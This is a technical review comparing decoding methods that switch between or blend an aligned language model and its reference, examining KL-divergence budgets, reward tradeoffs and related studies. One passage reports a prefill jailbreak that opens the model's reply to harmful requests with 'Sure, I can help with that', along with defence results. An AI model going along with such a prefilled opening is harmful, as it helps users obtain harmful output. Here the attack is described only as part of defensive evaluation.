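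For each setting, they recorded the average score from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a public reward model. They also summed the log-ratios between the decoding policy and the reference over each response, then averaged these sums. A token sampled from the reference has a log-ratio of zero, so this measurement agrees with the accounting above.

Qi and colleagues report that both rules gave a better tradeoff than mixing. Their evidence is a scatter plot without a table, so figures can only be estimated roughly from the plot. The horizontal axis runs from 0 to 20 nats, and the vertical axis covers about seven points of reward. They don't list the values of $t$, $b$ and $a$ that they tried or quantify the improvement.

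A gap between the curves that looks small on the plot could still be noticeable in practice, if the reward model's scores are well calibrated. Half a point is only one-fourteenth of the plot's height, but under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a response that scores half a point higher has a 62% chance of being preferred.

The team's plot of divergence by position gives a rough minimum length for the aligned openings. Its vertical axis stops at about 0.35 nats per token, so an opening of ten tokens adds at most about 3.5 nats, and reaching 10 nats requires at least about 29 aligned tokens. The real number would be higher, because the divergence falls after the opening. Length control results towards the middle of the reward-KL plot therefore involve at least a sentence or two from the aligned policy, and probably much more. They provide little evidence about switching after the first handful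 of tokens.

### How switching can beat an optimal method

Whole-response mixing provably gives the best tradeoff between divergence and the aligned policy's implicit reward. The experimental result is consistent with this, because the baseline mixed the models token by token and the plot shows FsfairX's reward instead of the implicit reward.

A small example shows how much the choice of reward can matter. Suppose a response has two independent answers, each good with probability 0.2 under the reference and 0.65 under the aligned policy, as in the earlier two-answer example at $\beta=0.5$. The aligned policy is optimal for a reward of one point per good answer. Length control that switches after the first answer has a KL divergence of 0.47 nats from the reference. Mixing with $a=0.71$ has the same total KL divergence, split equally between the two answers, and makes each one good with probability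 0.51. Because the answers are independent, mixing answer by answer is the same here as mixing whole responses.

| What the reward counts | Switching after the first answer | Mixing at $a=0.71$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| Only the first answer | 0.65 | 0.51 |

When the reward counts both answers, mixing gets more reward than switching, as the theorem implies. Switching gets 0.85, halfway between the reference's 0.4 and the aligned policy's 1.30, at half the aligned policy's divergence, so it is no better than the coin toss. When the reward counts only the first answer, switching gets the highest reward possible at its divergence. Mixing gets less because half of its divergence comes from the second answer, which doesn't affect the reward.

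If Qi and colleagues' result is correct, it suggests that their DPO model gains less FsfairX reward per nat from late or small changes in the response than mixing would need to keep up. The approximation in token-by-token mixing could also explain part of the gap. A comparison with whole-response mixing, which sequential Monte Carlo can approximate, would separate the two explanations.

### The reward model was not an independent judge

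FsfairX and the aligned policy are separate networks, but Qi and colleagues cite the same paper, *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), as a source for both. Dong, Xiong and colleagues first trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on public preference data. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on instructions and ran three rounds of DPO. In each round, the current model wrote several responses to each of 20,000 prompts, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst responses to each prompt became a training pair.

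FsfairX is therefore very probably the reward model that chose the aligned policy's training pairs, or a close relative of it. The policy had learned to produce text that the reward model scores highly, including any that it overrates. The plot shows how efficiently each decoding rule recovers a score that training had already targeted, not how good the responses are. A reward model with different training data, or human raters, might rank the three methods differently.

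Some of the test instructions may also have been in the policy's training data. Dong and colleagues used UltraFeedback as a source of prompts for the policy and to train the reward model, and Qi and colleagues drew part of their test set from UltraFeedback's training set. The aligned policy could behave differently on new prompts, where its training gives it less guidance and the reward model's scores are less reliable.

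This shared history also makes it more surprising that KL threshold decoding beats whole-response mixing. DPO trains a model towards the best policy for the preferences in its training pairs, and here those preferences came from a reward model like the one in the plot. If training had reached that optimum exactly, the implicit reward would equal the reward model's score, up to a constant for each prompt, and no method could beat whole-response mixing on this plot. In practice, DPO uses a limited number of pairs, and its loss compares complete responses, so training provides no direct information about which tokens led to the higher score. DPO may therefore change many tokens that don't affect the score. Switching to the reference model would undo those changes and remove some of the KL divergence.

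### Response length as a possible explanation

Dong and colleagues found that their aligned model wrote much longer responses than the supervised baseline, and they suspected a bias in the reward model. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* describes length bias as a particularly significant weakness of reward models. The bias measured in Dong's reward model was small. Among the supervised baseline's responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.06 for Dong's reward model and 0.19 for an older one, UltraRM-13B.

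A weak correlation can still have a large effect after several rounds of training on the best and worst of many samples. When Dong and colleagues subtracted a small per-character penalty from the reward, the average response length on the Arena-Hard benchmark fell from 656 to 382. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 31.3% to 38.1%, but its score on Arena-Hard fell from 29.1% to 22.1%. A comparison of these models can therefore depend heavily on how the evaluation treats length.

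The three decoding methods probably produce responses of different lengths. Mixing uses the aligned policy at every position, including where the response could end, so it keeps some of that policy's tendency to write more. Under length control, the reference model usually determines when the response ends, but if the aligned policy's opening introduces a list of ten items, the response will be long whichever model continues it. Under threshold control, the reference model determines whether the response ends whenever the two models' predictions are close.

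Response length affects both axes of the plot. With mixing, each additional token usually adds some divergence. With length control, tokens after the switch add none, so a long response has the same divergence as a short one with the same opening. If switching produced shorter responses, a reward model that favours length would give them slightly lower scores, and their true advantage would be larger than the plot shows. If aligned openings led the reference model to write at length, switching would gain reward for the extra text without adding divergence. Qi and colleagues don't report response lengths for this experiment, so either is possible. Average lengths for each setting, or a comparison restricted to responses of similar length, would help settle the question.

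### What the comparison can say about early tokens

Qi and colleagues take the success of both rules as confirmation that the reward signal lies in the early part of the response. Length control tests that idea for one pair of 8-billion-parameter models from a single training recipe. Threshold control selects positions by their divergence, wherever they occur, so it tests a different idea. Large divergences tend to come early in this pair of models, which makes it hard to tell whether early position or large divergence explains the results.

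Length control and KL threshold decoding would give different results for a model like those of Sun and colleagues, because a suitable threshold would keep the larger late changes that length control loses. But a threshold also keeps every large difference in formatting or wording that doesn't affect quality.

Two further tests could show whether position matters. The first reverses the order, so that the reference policy writes the opening and the aligned policy writes the rest. If most of the reward comes from the opening, this version should gain much less than length control at the same divergence. The second takes tokens from the aligned policy at random positions, as often as needed to match the divergence of either length control or KL threshold decoding. If random positions did equally well, the advantage over mixing would come from switching between the policies, regardless of where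 the switches happen. Both tests need only the same two models and a small change to the decoding program.

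## Does other evidence support switching between models?

Other researchers have also built decoders that alternate between an aligned model and its reference, or a stand-in for one of them. They switch under different rules from Xuan Qi and colleagues and run different tests. In the three main studies, the reference is a pre-trained model with no instruction training, so an aligned model can improve on it more than on an SFT checkpoint.

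### A small model writes the opening

In *Well Begun is Half Done*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a small aligned model begin each response and a much larger pre-trained model finish it. They call this Weak-to-Strong Decoding (WSD) and use it to avoid training the large model.

They first checked whether openings are the hard part. For more than 700 prompts, they took the first 100 tokens of a well-aligned response and had pre-trained models write nine other openings of the same length. The pre-trained models gave the aligned openings only middling probability, but continuing from those openings produced high-reward responses. The models also predicted the next 50 tokens better when they started further into an aligned response, with most of the improvement near the beginning.

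In WSD the small model drafts a response $y$, and the large model, here the reference, computes the probability it would have given to each drafted token. The large model takes over after token $k$, the first point at which the geometric mean of its last $w$ probabilities reaches a threshold $\gamma$:

$$k=\min\Big\{i:\Big(\prod_{j=i-w+1}^{i}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})\Big)^{1/w}\ge\gamma\Big\}$$

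Song and colleagues used $w=6$ and $\gamma=0.8$, and limited the draft to 512 tokens. If five of the last six tokens have probability 0.9, the sixth needs a probability of at least 0.44 to trigger the switch. The small model's probabilities cannot exceed 1, so at the switch the average log-ratio between the two models over those six tokens is at most $\ln(1/0.8)$, or 0.22 nats. WSD is therefore a form of length control that adapts the cutoff to each response, switching only once the models have started to agree.

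The small model, Pilot-3B, is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that the team trained further with DPO on about 31,000 prompts about general helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. These are the results with Llama-3.1-70B as the large model:

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-70B alone | With WSD |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected win rate | 2.48% | 23.65% |
| Arena-Hard | 4.7 | 16.2 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 45.9% | 85.4% |
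| GSM8K (mathematics) | 82.34% | 82.49% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 51.8% | 53.1% |

On AlpacaEval 2, the best competing method, which puts example answers in the prompt, scored 9.82%. The judging was also more independent than in Xuan Qi and colleagues' experiment, because the reward model ArmoRM picked the training pairs for Pilot-3B and a different model, GPT-4-turbo, judged the answers.

The comparison leaves out Pilot-3B writing the whole response, which is an important baseline. Song and colleagues chart its AlpacaEval 2 score separately, to show what DPO added, but do not rank it against WSD. The ablations suggest that the small model contributes a lot. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate rose sharply with a higher threshold or a wider window, both of which delay the switch. Raising the maximum draft length above 256 tokens also helped, so some drafts must have been longer than that. On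 TruthfulQA, the draft and the whole response had the same 512-token limit, so Pilot-3B could have written some answers entirely by itself.

The large model also contributed. When Pilot-3B was kept as the draft model, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 grew as the size of Gemma 2 increased from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters.

The division of labour is clearer in mathematics. Pilot-3B alone solves 77.26% of GSM8K problems and Gemma-2-2B solves 33.59%. When Pilot-3B wrote the openings and Gemma-2-2B finished, accuracy was only 39.12%, about an eighth of the way from Gemma-2-2B's score to Pilot-3B's. Switches came earlier on GSM8K than on AlpacaEval 2, so Gemma-2-2B did most of the calculation. A good opening can set the style and direction of an answer, but it does not give the second model abilities it lacks. The same limitation applies to length control.

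The switch also tends to come later than the word "opening" suggests. In a sample of 100 AlpacaEval responses, it came partway through a detailed answer in 57 and during the analysis of the question in 33. Song and colleagues conclude that the large model continues in the draft's helpful style.

### Switching where the base model is uncertain

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, switch back and forth between models throughout the response, using only the pre-trained model's uncertainty to decide when. To test whether that uncertainty predicts where an aligned model's choice of token would differ, they had aligned models answer questions and counted a position as alignment-related if the aligned model's top token was not among the pre-trained model's top three. For Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, the pre-trained model's highest next-token probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of positions,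 but these included over 80% of the alignment-related ones.

The decoding rule therefore depends on the pre-trained model's highest next-token probability at each step. If that probability is at or above a threshold, the pre-trained model writes the next token; otherwise, a small aligned model writes the next word. At those points the small model also generates up to 16 tokens ahead, and if it reaches the end of the response within them, the program keeps all of its text and stops.

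The table gives average accuracy on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Large and small model | Large, pre-trained | Small, aligned | Large, aligned | Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B and 7B | 33.8% | 42.5% | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 2B | 12.4% | 55.7% | 74.4% | 70.3% |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9% | 31.3% | 39.2% | 40.8% |

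Nudging outperformed both models it combined and came close to the large aligned model. The small model supplied around 10% of the tokens in most cases. As in WSD, the choice of large model mattered most. Results improved a lot with a larger pre-trained model but only a little with a larger nudging model.

Some of the gain comes from getting the pre-trained model to answer in a usable form. Gemma-2-27B scored 6.7% on GSM8K in this test, but 82.56% in Song and colleagues' test, where the prompt included four worked examples, so it could evidently do the arithmetic. Pre-trained models often answer and then continue with an invented question. Fei and colleagues graded mathematics by the last number in the response, which could then come from the invented question. A small aligned model corrects much of this by starting a step-by-step solution and stopping at the right place. Xuan Qi and colleagues'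 reference policy is an SFT checkpoint, which already does both, so the same rule would probably improve it less.

Fei and colleagues also compared nudging with a method that blends two models at every token. On 200 questions per benchmark, nudging averaged 58.0%, 70.9% and 42.0% for the three model families, against 48.0%, 65.9% and 36.9% for the blend. These results give only limited support for switching over mixing, because the blend was an equally weighted average of each model's five most probable tokens, not a weighted geometric mean with an adjustable coefficient. About two-thirds of nudging's lead with Gemma 2 also came from one benchmark, a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words. On the three mathematics benchmarks, the blend did slightly better on average for Gemma 2.

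Switching on uncertainty takes less computation than switching on divergence, because the aligned model has to generate text only where the pre-trained model is uncertain. With stored computation, Llama-2-70B ran at 0.87 times its normal speed under nudging. But uncertainty is a less precise signal. A model can be uncertain because many wordings are acceptable, and an aligned model might be equally uncertain there. A model can also be confident where training has changed the answer, as the Qwen team found for DAPO. A rule based only on uncertainty would leave those positions to the reference model.

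Switching models for a single word can also make the output worse. Fei and colleagues asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. The small model wrote "You", and the large models then continued with ordinary sentences that broke the rule.

### Replacing the aligned model with a reward gradient

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, also intervened at uncertain positions, but without an aligned model. Their method, GGRO, measures uncertainty by entropy, which depends on the whole next-token distribution instead of only its highest probability. The model generates text greedily until the entropy passes a threshold, which ends the segment. GGRO then uses the gradient of a reward model to choose a different first token that should raise the reward, and the model rewrites the segment from there. After up to eight attempts,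 GGRO keeps the segment with the highest reward and starts the next one.

One kind of attack starts the model's reply to a harmful request with "Sure, I can help with that." On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GGRO cut this attack's success rate from 54.0% to 26.2%, while best-of-64 cut it to 34.3%. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 44.1% to 54.0% with GGRO and to 52.5% with best-of-64. The difference between the two methods on MMLU-Pro is about three questions out of 210.

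The ablations separate the two parts of the method:

| Version | Attack success | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full GGRO | 26.0% | 54.0% |
| No gradient, only the best of several sampled segments | 38.0% | 52.9% |
| Highest probability in place of entropy | 32.0% | 52.4% |

Entropy did better than Fei and colleagues' signal, although neither ablation compares uncertain positions with random ones. Attacks also succeeded less often when more tokens were inserted. On a set of 100 harmful prompts, 26% of attacks succeeded when inserted tokens made up 9.7% of the text, and 38% succeeded when they made up 6.3%. Lin and Zhang show that a few well-placed tokens can redirect a response, but they found each token by searching for high reward, so the result is little evidence of whether an aligned policy's own tokens would be as effective.

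### Swapping tokens where the models diverge

The closest test of KL threshold decoding is in *Sparse but Critical*. The Qwen team measured where reinforcement learning had changed Qwen2.5-32B and tested whether those changes account for the model's better results in mathematics. Two of the team, Shaohang Wei and Guoyin Wang, also worked on WSD, so the two studies are not fully independent, though they use different methods and tasks.

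In this procedure, called cross-sampling, a primary model generates the text by default, but an intervention model chooses the next token wherever the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. In the forward test, the pre-trained model is primary and the trained model intervenes, which is the threshold rule with a different measure of divergence. The reverse test swaps their roles, so the trained model generates most of the text, but the pre-trained model chooses the tokens where the two differ most.

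The team also capped the number of interventions at $k$, after which the primary model wrote the rest of the response alone. Raising $k$ step by step shows how accuracy builds up, and the table gives the $k$ at which it roughly reached the other model's level. Some interventions make no difference because both models would have sampled the same token, so the table lists changed tokens separately.

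| Competition, trained model | Test | Switches | Tokens changed | Share of text changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Forward | 75 | 38 | 3.86% | 8.2% to over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Reverse | 51 | 29 | 5% | 25.5% to under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Forward | 410 | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% to over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Reverse | 258 | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% to under 8.5% |
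| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Forward | 26 | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% to over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Reverse | 53 | 31 | 4.73% | 12.7% to under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Forward | 326 | 230 | 6.47% | 5% to over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Reverse | 261 | 181 | 9.89% | 32% to under 4.5% |

The two tests support each other, since adding the trained model's tokens at high-divergence positions is enough to recover its accuracy and removing them is enough to lose it. In the forward test on AIME 2025, the combination with SimpleRL did slightly better than SimpleRL alone. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so the advantage is less than half a problem and may be noise. Forward and reverse tests with Mistral-Small-24B showed the same pattern.

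The team also ran a version of the random-position test that Xuan Qi and colleagues' experiment lacks. On AIME 2024, they replaced tokens in the pre-trained model's text with DAPO's tokens at random positions, and accuracy rose much more slowly than with the divergence rule. The choice of positions therefore matters. The test doesn't show that the divergence rule gains more accuracy per nat of divergence, because it compares equal numbers of replaced tokens. The two models hardly differ at most positions, so random replacements add very little divergence as well as little accuracy.

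The curves for different values of $k$ are relevant to length control because, in both cases, the primary model writes the rest of the response after a certain point. Accuracy improved with the first few interventions and kept rising steadily as the team allowed more. If the opening held most of the benefit, accuracy would have jumped early and then levelled off. In the SimpleRL test on AIME 2024, the 38 changed tokens lay in responses of very roughly 1,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the opening word "Alright" also suggests that the opening doesn't hold most of the benefit, since most of that model's gain depended on later choices.

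### What the cross-sampling bound guarantees

The Qwen team prove a bound for a version of cross-sampling that uses KL divergence as its gate. The intervention model $\pi_{\text{int}}$ takes over wherever $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{prim}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{int}})$ for the next token is above $\varepsilon$, where $\pi_{\text{prim}}$ is the primary model. If $N_0$ is the number of positions without a switch, the combined policy $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ satisfies

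$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{mix}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{int}})\le\varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{mix}}}[N_0]$$

The proof uses the chain rule. At a switched position, the combined policy matches the intervention model, so the divergence there is zero. At every other position, it matches the primary model, and the gate limits the divergence to at most $\varepsilon$. With a threshold of 0.01 nats and 900 unswitched positions, the combined policy is within 9 nats of the intervention model. The actual divergence is usually much lower because most unswitched positions have divergences far below the threshold.

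In the forward test, the intervention model is the aligned one, so the bound limits how far the decoder is from the aligned policy but not how far it is from the reference.

It also doesn't apply directly to Xuan Qi and colleagues' rule, whose gate measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the aligned policy to the reference. In the earlier example where training removed the word "Sorry", that divergence was 0.529 nats, so with a threshold of 0.6 the rule would use the reference at that position. The divergence from the decoder to the aligned policy would then be infinite, so no multiple of the threshold could bound it.

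The same argument does give a mirror-image result for their rule. Averaging over text from the aligned policy instead, and writing $\pi_b$ for the threshold decoder,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{al}}\,\|\,\pi_b)\le b\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{al}}}[N_0]$$

In the six-token example with $b=0.35$, the three unswitched positions have divergences of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02 nats. Their sum, the left-hand side, is 0.37 nats, and the bound is 1.05 nats. A developer could use the bound to limit how much of the aligned policy's behaviour the decoder loses, but it can't replace a KL budget, which limits the distance from the reference.

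Neither version covers the Qwen team's own experiments, which used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The team prove a similar bound for that measure, but the bound requires a gate that weights the two models at each position by how likely each is to have produced the text so far. The experiments used the ordinary Jensen–Shannon gate, which weights them equally.

### A few tokens can still carry a large divergence

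None of these studies plots reward against KL divergence. They report accuracy, win rates or attack success, so they show that switching can recover the benefits of alignment but not how much divergence it causes. For some of the combinations, the usual per-token KL divergence is undefined. Song and colleagues and Fei and colleagues both combined a Llama model with Gemma 2, and the two model families divide text into different tokens.

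The thresholds used in cross-sampling allow a rough estimate of its KL divergence from the reference. When two distributions are fairly similar, the KL divergence is about three to four times the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The forward test with SimpleRL on AIME 2024 used a threshold of 0.03, so each of its 75 switches would add at least about 0.09 nats, or 7 nats in all. The test with DAPO used a threshold of 0.08 and made 410 switches, which comes to about 100 nats. These estimates are crude, partly because the team measured divergence after discarding each model's less probable tokens. Still, 100 nats is five times the full KL range of Xuan Qi and colleagues' plot, which suggests that changing 8% of the tokens can move a decoder very far from its reference.

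The Qwen team could properly compare switching with mixing with little extra work, since their setup already runs both models at every position. For each threshold, they could sum the KL divergence at the switched positions and plot accuracy against that total. Mixing the same two models at several coefficients would give the baseline.

The evidence favours choosing where to switch based on the text over using a fixed early cutoff. Accuracy in the cross-sampling tests kept rising as interventions accumulated along the response, and WSD did better on open-ended requests when the aligned model wrote for longer. Length control could capture those later gains only with a cutoff of hundreds of tokens or more, and it would then also include every small difference between the models before the cutoff.

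## How can total divergence be kept under a fixed limit?

To keep total divergence from the reference under a fixed limit, a decoder has to work out how much each token will add before sampling it. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) does this by blending two models and adjusting the blend at every position. Its purpose is to limit the copying of copyrighted text, not to raise reward. The reference is a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The other model, which takes the place of the aligned policy, is a larger "risky" one that may have memorised copyrighted books. For every prompt, the decoding policy's KL divergence from the safe model must be at most $K$ nats.

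### The closest blend within the limit

Ideally the decoder would use whichever policy is closest to the risky model among all those within $K$ nats of the safe one. Finding that policy would mean searching over complete responses, so He and colleagues solve a smaller problem at each position. With a limit of $k_t$ nats for token $t$, they look for the next-token distribution $p$ that solves

$$\min_p\ \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{risky}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le k_t$$

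If the risky model is already within the limit, the answer is the risky model itself. Otherwise, putting a price $\lambda$ on divergence from the reference turns the problem into minimising a sum, which simplifies to

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{risky}})+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=(1+\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_a)+\text{constant}$$

$$\pi_a\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-a}\,\pi_{\text{risky}}^{a},\qquad a=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

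The sum is smallest when $p=\pi_a$, a weighted geometric mean of the two models. This is token-by-token mixing, except that the coefficient $a$ changes from one token to the next.

The blend's divergence from the reference rises steadily with $a$, so exactly one value of $a$ reaches the limit. In the "Sure" and "Sorry" table from the first section, the two models diverge by 0.237 nats. If the limit is 0.1, the right value lies between $a=0.5$, where the blend's divergence is 0.081 nats, and $a=0.75$, where it is 0.157. Narrowing this range gives $a\approx0.57$, where "Sure" has a probability of 0.70 and "Sorry" 0.19. He et al. speed up the search with Newton's method, which uses the slope of the curve to choose the next guess. If a guess falls outside the current range, they halve the range instead. The search takes at most about 20 steps and needs no further runs of either model.

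The same blend, a geometric mean, would also suit an aligned policy, because it has the highest average implicit reward of any next-token distribution within the limit.

### Why the limits add up

The chain rule turns these per-token limits into a limit for the whole response:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]\le\sum_t k_t\le K$$

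The first inequality holds because the decoder stays within the limit after every possible partial text, including ones it rarely reaches. The developer therefore knows that the limit holds without generating test responses, whereas length control and KL threshold control would require them.

He and colleagues apply the sampling temperature and a penalty on repeated words to both models before they compute the blend. The method therefore limits divergence from the safe model with those settings, not from its unmodified probabilities.

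### Saving unspent budget

The simplest schedule gives every token the same limit, $k=K/T_{\max}$, where $T_{\max}$ is the maximum response length. This wastes most of the budget, because the models agree at many positions and the unused allowance disappears. He and colleagues carry it forward instead. If $d_i$ is the divergence that the decoder actually incurred at token $i$, the limit for token $t$ is

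$$k_t=\max\Big(0,\ t\,k-\sum_{i<t}d_i-\delta\Big)$$

where $\delta$ is a deduction for suspicious prompts. Here are three steps with $k=0.3$ and no deduction:

| Token | Limit | Risky model's divergence | Spent | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The decoder samples the first two tokens directly from the risky model. At the third, it has to blend the risky model with the safe one, but the divergence can reach 0.75 nats, where a constant limit would allow 0.30. Total divergence after $t$ tokens never exceeds $tk$, so a complete response stays within $K$.

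The deduction $\delta$ depends on the prompt. He et al. compare the two models' probabilities for each token of the prompt and average the five largest log-ratios in the risky model's favour. A high average suggests that the risky model has memorised the text. With $\delta=0.4$ in the example, the first token would come from the safe model alone, and the limit at the third token would fall to 0.40.

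The saving rule carries unused budget forward but doesn't let a token use later tokens' shares, which matters for aligned models whose divergence peaks early. In the earlier six-token example, the aligned policy diverged by 1.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.02 nats. With $K=1.8$, the rule allows only 0.3 nats at each of the first three tokens, and total divergence is 1.37 nats. Making the whole budget available at once would allow 1.2 nats at the first token and 0.6 at the second. Restraining the aligned policy most in the opening helps against copying, which in He and colleagues' tests mostly began near the start of the continuation, but it is probably a drawback when the opening contains the useful changes.

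### The copying experiments

He and colleagues paired two safe models with three risky ones and had each pair continue passages from 16 copyrighted novels. They measured overlap with the real text in six ways, and defined the copying gap as the difference between the risky model's overlap and the safe model's. The method closed at least 75% of this gap in all six pairs, which met the cut-off they chose for strong protection, although their summary says it closes "up to 75%".

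The table compares the best scores among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported, and fluency is a language model's rating from 1 to 5. Each competing score is the highest that any other method achieved on that measure.

| Safe and risky model | Factuality, best competitor | Factuality, Anchored | Fluency, best competitor | Fluency, Anchored |
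|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma 1.8B, Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 53% | 3.77 | 4.02 |
| Comma 7B, Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 52% | 3.90 | 4.23 |
| TinyComma 1.8B, Qwen 2.5 72B | 37% | 48% | 3.80 | 4.27 |
| Comma 7B, Qwen 2.5 72B | 42% | 49% | 3.98 | 4.30 |
| TinyComma 1.8B, Llama 4 Scout | 47% | 56% | 3.97 | 4.43 |
| Comma 7B, Llama 4 Scout | 37% | 56% | 4.30 | 4.46 |

On its own, Comma 7B scored 4.1 for fluency but only 16% for factuality, so in its three pairs the risky model mainly contributed knowledge. The limit also blocks some of that knowledge. As He and colleagues raised $k$, accuracy recovered quickly for famous people and more slowly for obscure ones, because the safe model assigns a rare fact as low a probability as a memorised sentence.

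Only the first pair shares a vocabulary. For the others, the team converted both models' predictions into next-byte probabilities and applied the same rule to bytes. In the first pair, generation was about 1.1 times slower than with the risky model alone, and the amount of arithmetic rose by only 2.6% because the safe model is much smaller. An aligned policy and its reference are usually the same size, so the arithmetic would roughly double, as it does for ordinary mixing.

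None of these experiments paired an aligned model with its own SFT checkpoint or measured reward. They show that a decoder can remain useful under a guaranteed limit on divergence, but not how much reward it would keep.

### Bounded rewards and restricted token sets

A limit on the reward also limits divergence. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* proves the bound of $TB/\beta$ nats mentioned earlier, for decoders that multiply each token's reference probability by $e^{Q/\beta}$, where $Q$ is a predicted reward between 0 and $B$. Dividing by the average weight $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every weight is at least 1, so $C$ is too, and the log-ratio for any token is

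$$\log\frac{\pi(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)}=\frac{Q}{\beta}-\log C\le\frac{B}{\beta}$$

Summing the per-token bound over $T$ tokens gives $TB/\beta$. The result is so loose partly because it bounds the log-ratio of every response as well as the average.

A limit on only the average log-ratio, which is the KL divergence, can be much tighter. As $1/\beta$ increases, the divergence at each token grows at a rate of $1/\beta$ times the variance of the score. A score between 0 and $B$ has a variance of at most $B^2/4$, so the divergence at each token is at most $B^2/(8\beta^2)$. For the earlier example of 100 tokens with $B=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, this gives a limit of 50 nats instead of 200. Reweighting whole responses would apply the reward only once, so the log-ratio could not exceed $B/\beta$, or 2 nats, at any length.

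The proof assumes that the decoder samples its tokens. *Reward Shaping* always chose the highest-scoring token in its experiments, so the bound does not cover them. If the reference model's most likely token has a probability of 0.1, always choosing it adds 2.3 nats to the divergence, even when the reward is zero everywhere.

Restricting the choice of tokens gives a limit that needs no reward at all. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When All Rollouts Fail*, wanted training examples for problems that a model always got wrong. They let a teacher model see an expert's solution and allowed the student to sample only tokens that ranked highly under both models. The student's probabilities for the allowed tokens keep their proportions, so if those tokens had a combined probability $Z$, each one's probability is divided by $Z$. Every log-ratio is then $-\log Z$, and so is the divergence:

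$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\log Z$$

Here the divergence is measured from the student. In the "Sure" and "Sorry" table, banning "Sorry" leaves allowed tokens with a total probability of 0.6, which gives a divergence of 0.51 nats. Wang and colleagues also proved that any further reweighting among the allowed tokens increases the divergence.

Joint decoding limits the divergence at each token by setting a minimum, $Z_{\min}$, for the total probability the student assigns to the allowed tokens. At each position, the program allows more of the teacher's top choices until they reach that minimum. If they never do, it samples from the student without restriction. Each token therefore adds at most $-\log Z_{\min}$ to the divergence, or 0.69 nats when $Z_{\min}=0.5$. This method produced a correct solution for up to 80% of the problems on which every ordinary attempt had failed.

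The same formula applies to top-p sampling, a common setting that keeps only the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches $p$. At $p=0.9$, the KL divergence from the unfiltered model is at most 0.105 nats per token. Over 500 tokens, this could add up to 53 nats.

### Penalties, caps and gates

A KL penalty, a cap and a disagreement gate can all keep a decoder closer to its reference, but they guarantee different things.

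| Control | Setting | Guaranteed limit on distance from the reference | Where the models disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, as in RLHF | $\beta$ | None in general; $B/\beta$ for the exact optimum if rewards lie between 0 and $B$ | Moves as far as the reward justifies |
| Cap, as in Anchored Decoding | $K$ | $K$ nats on every prompt | Blends towards the reference |
| Gate, as in KL threshold control | $b$ | None | Samples from the aligned policy |

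A penalty is subtracted from the reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of divergence. This is useful if the reward is trustworthy, because the policy moves further on prompts where there is more to gain. A cap limits divergence however high the reward is, including when the reward model is wrong.

A gate can enforce a cap by sampling from the risky model only where its divergence is within the current limit, and from the safe model everywhere else. He and colleagues tested this decoder and found that it obeys the same budget as their blend but gives a worse tradeoff between copying and quality. When the divergence is slightly over the limit, the gate discards everything the risky model would contribute, while the blend keeps most of it.

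They also tested two decoders that resemble length control. One uses the risky model until the budget runs out, then switches permanently to the safe model. The other starts with the safe model and switches to the risky one after a set number of tokens. Both did worse than the blend with saved budget, as did a blend with a constant limit per token. These results favour blending over switching, but they come from a task in which large divergences are often harmful. KL threshold control assumes that large divergences are often useful, so the results may not carry over to it.

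### What an average can hide

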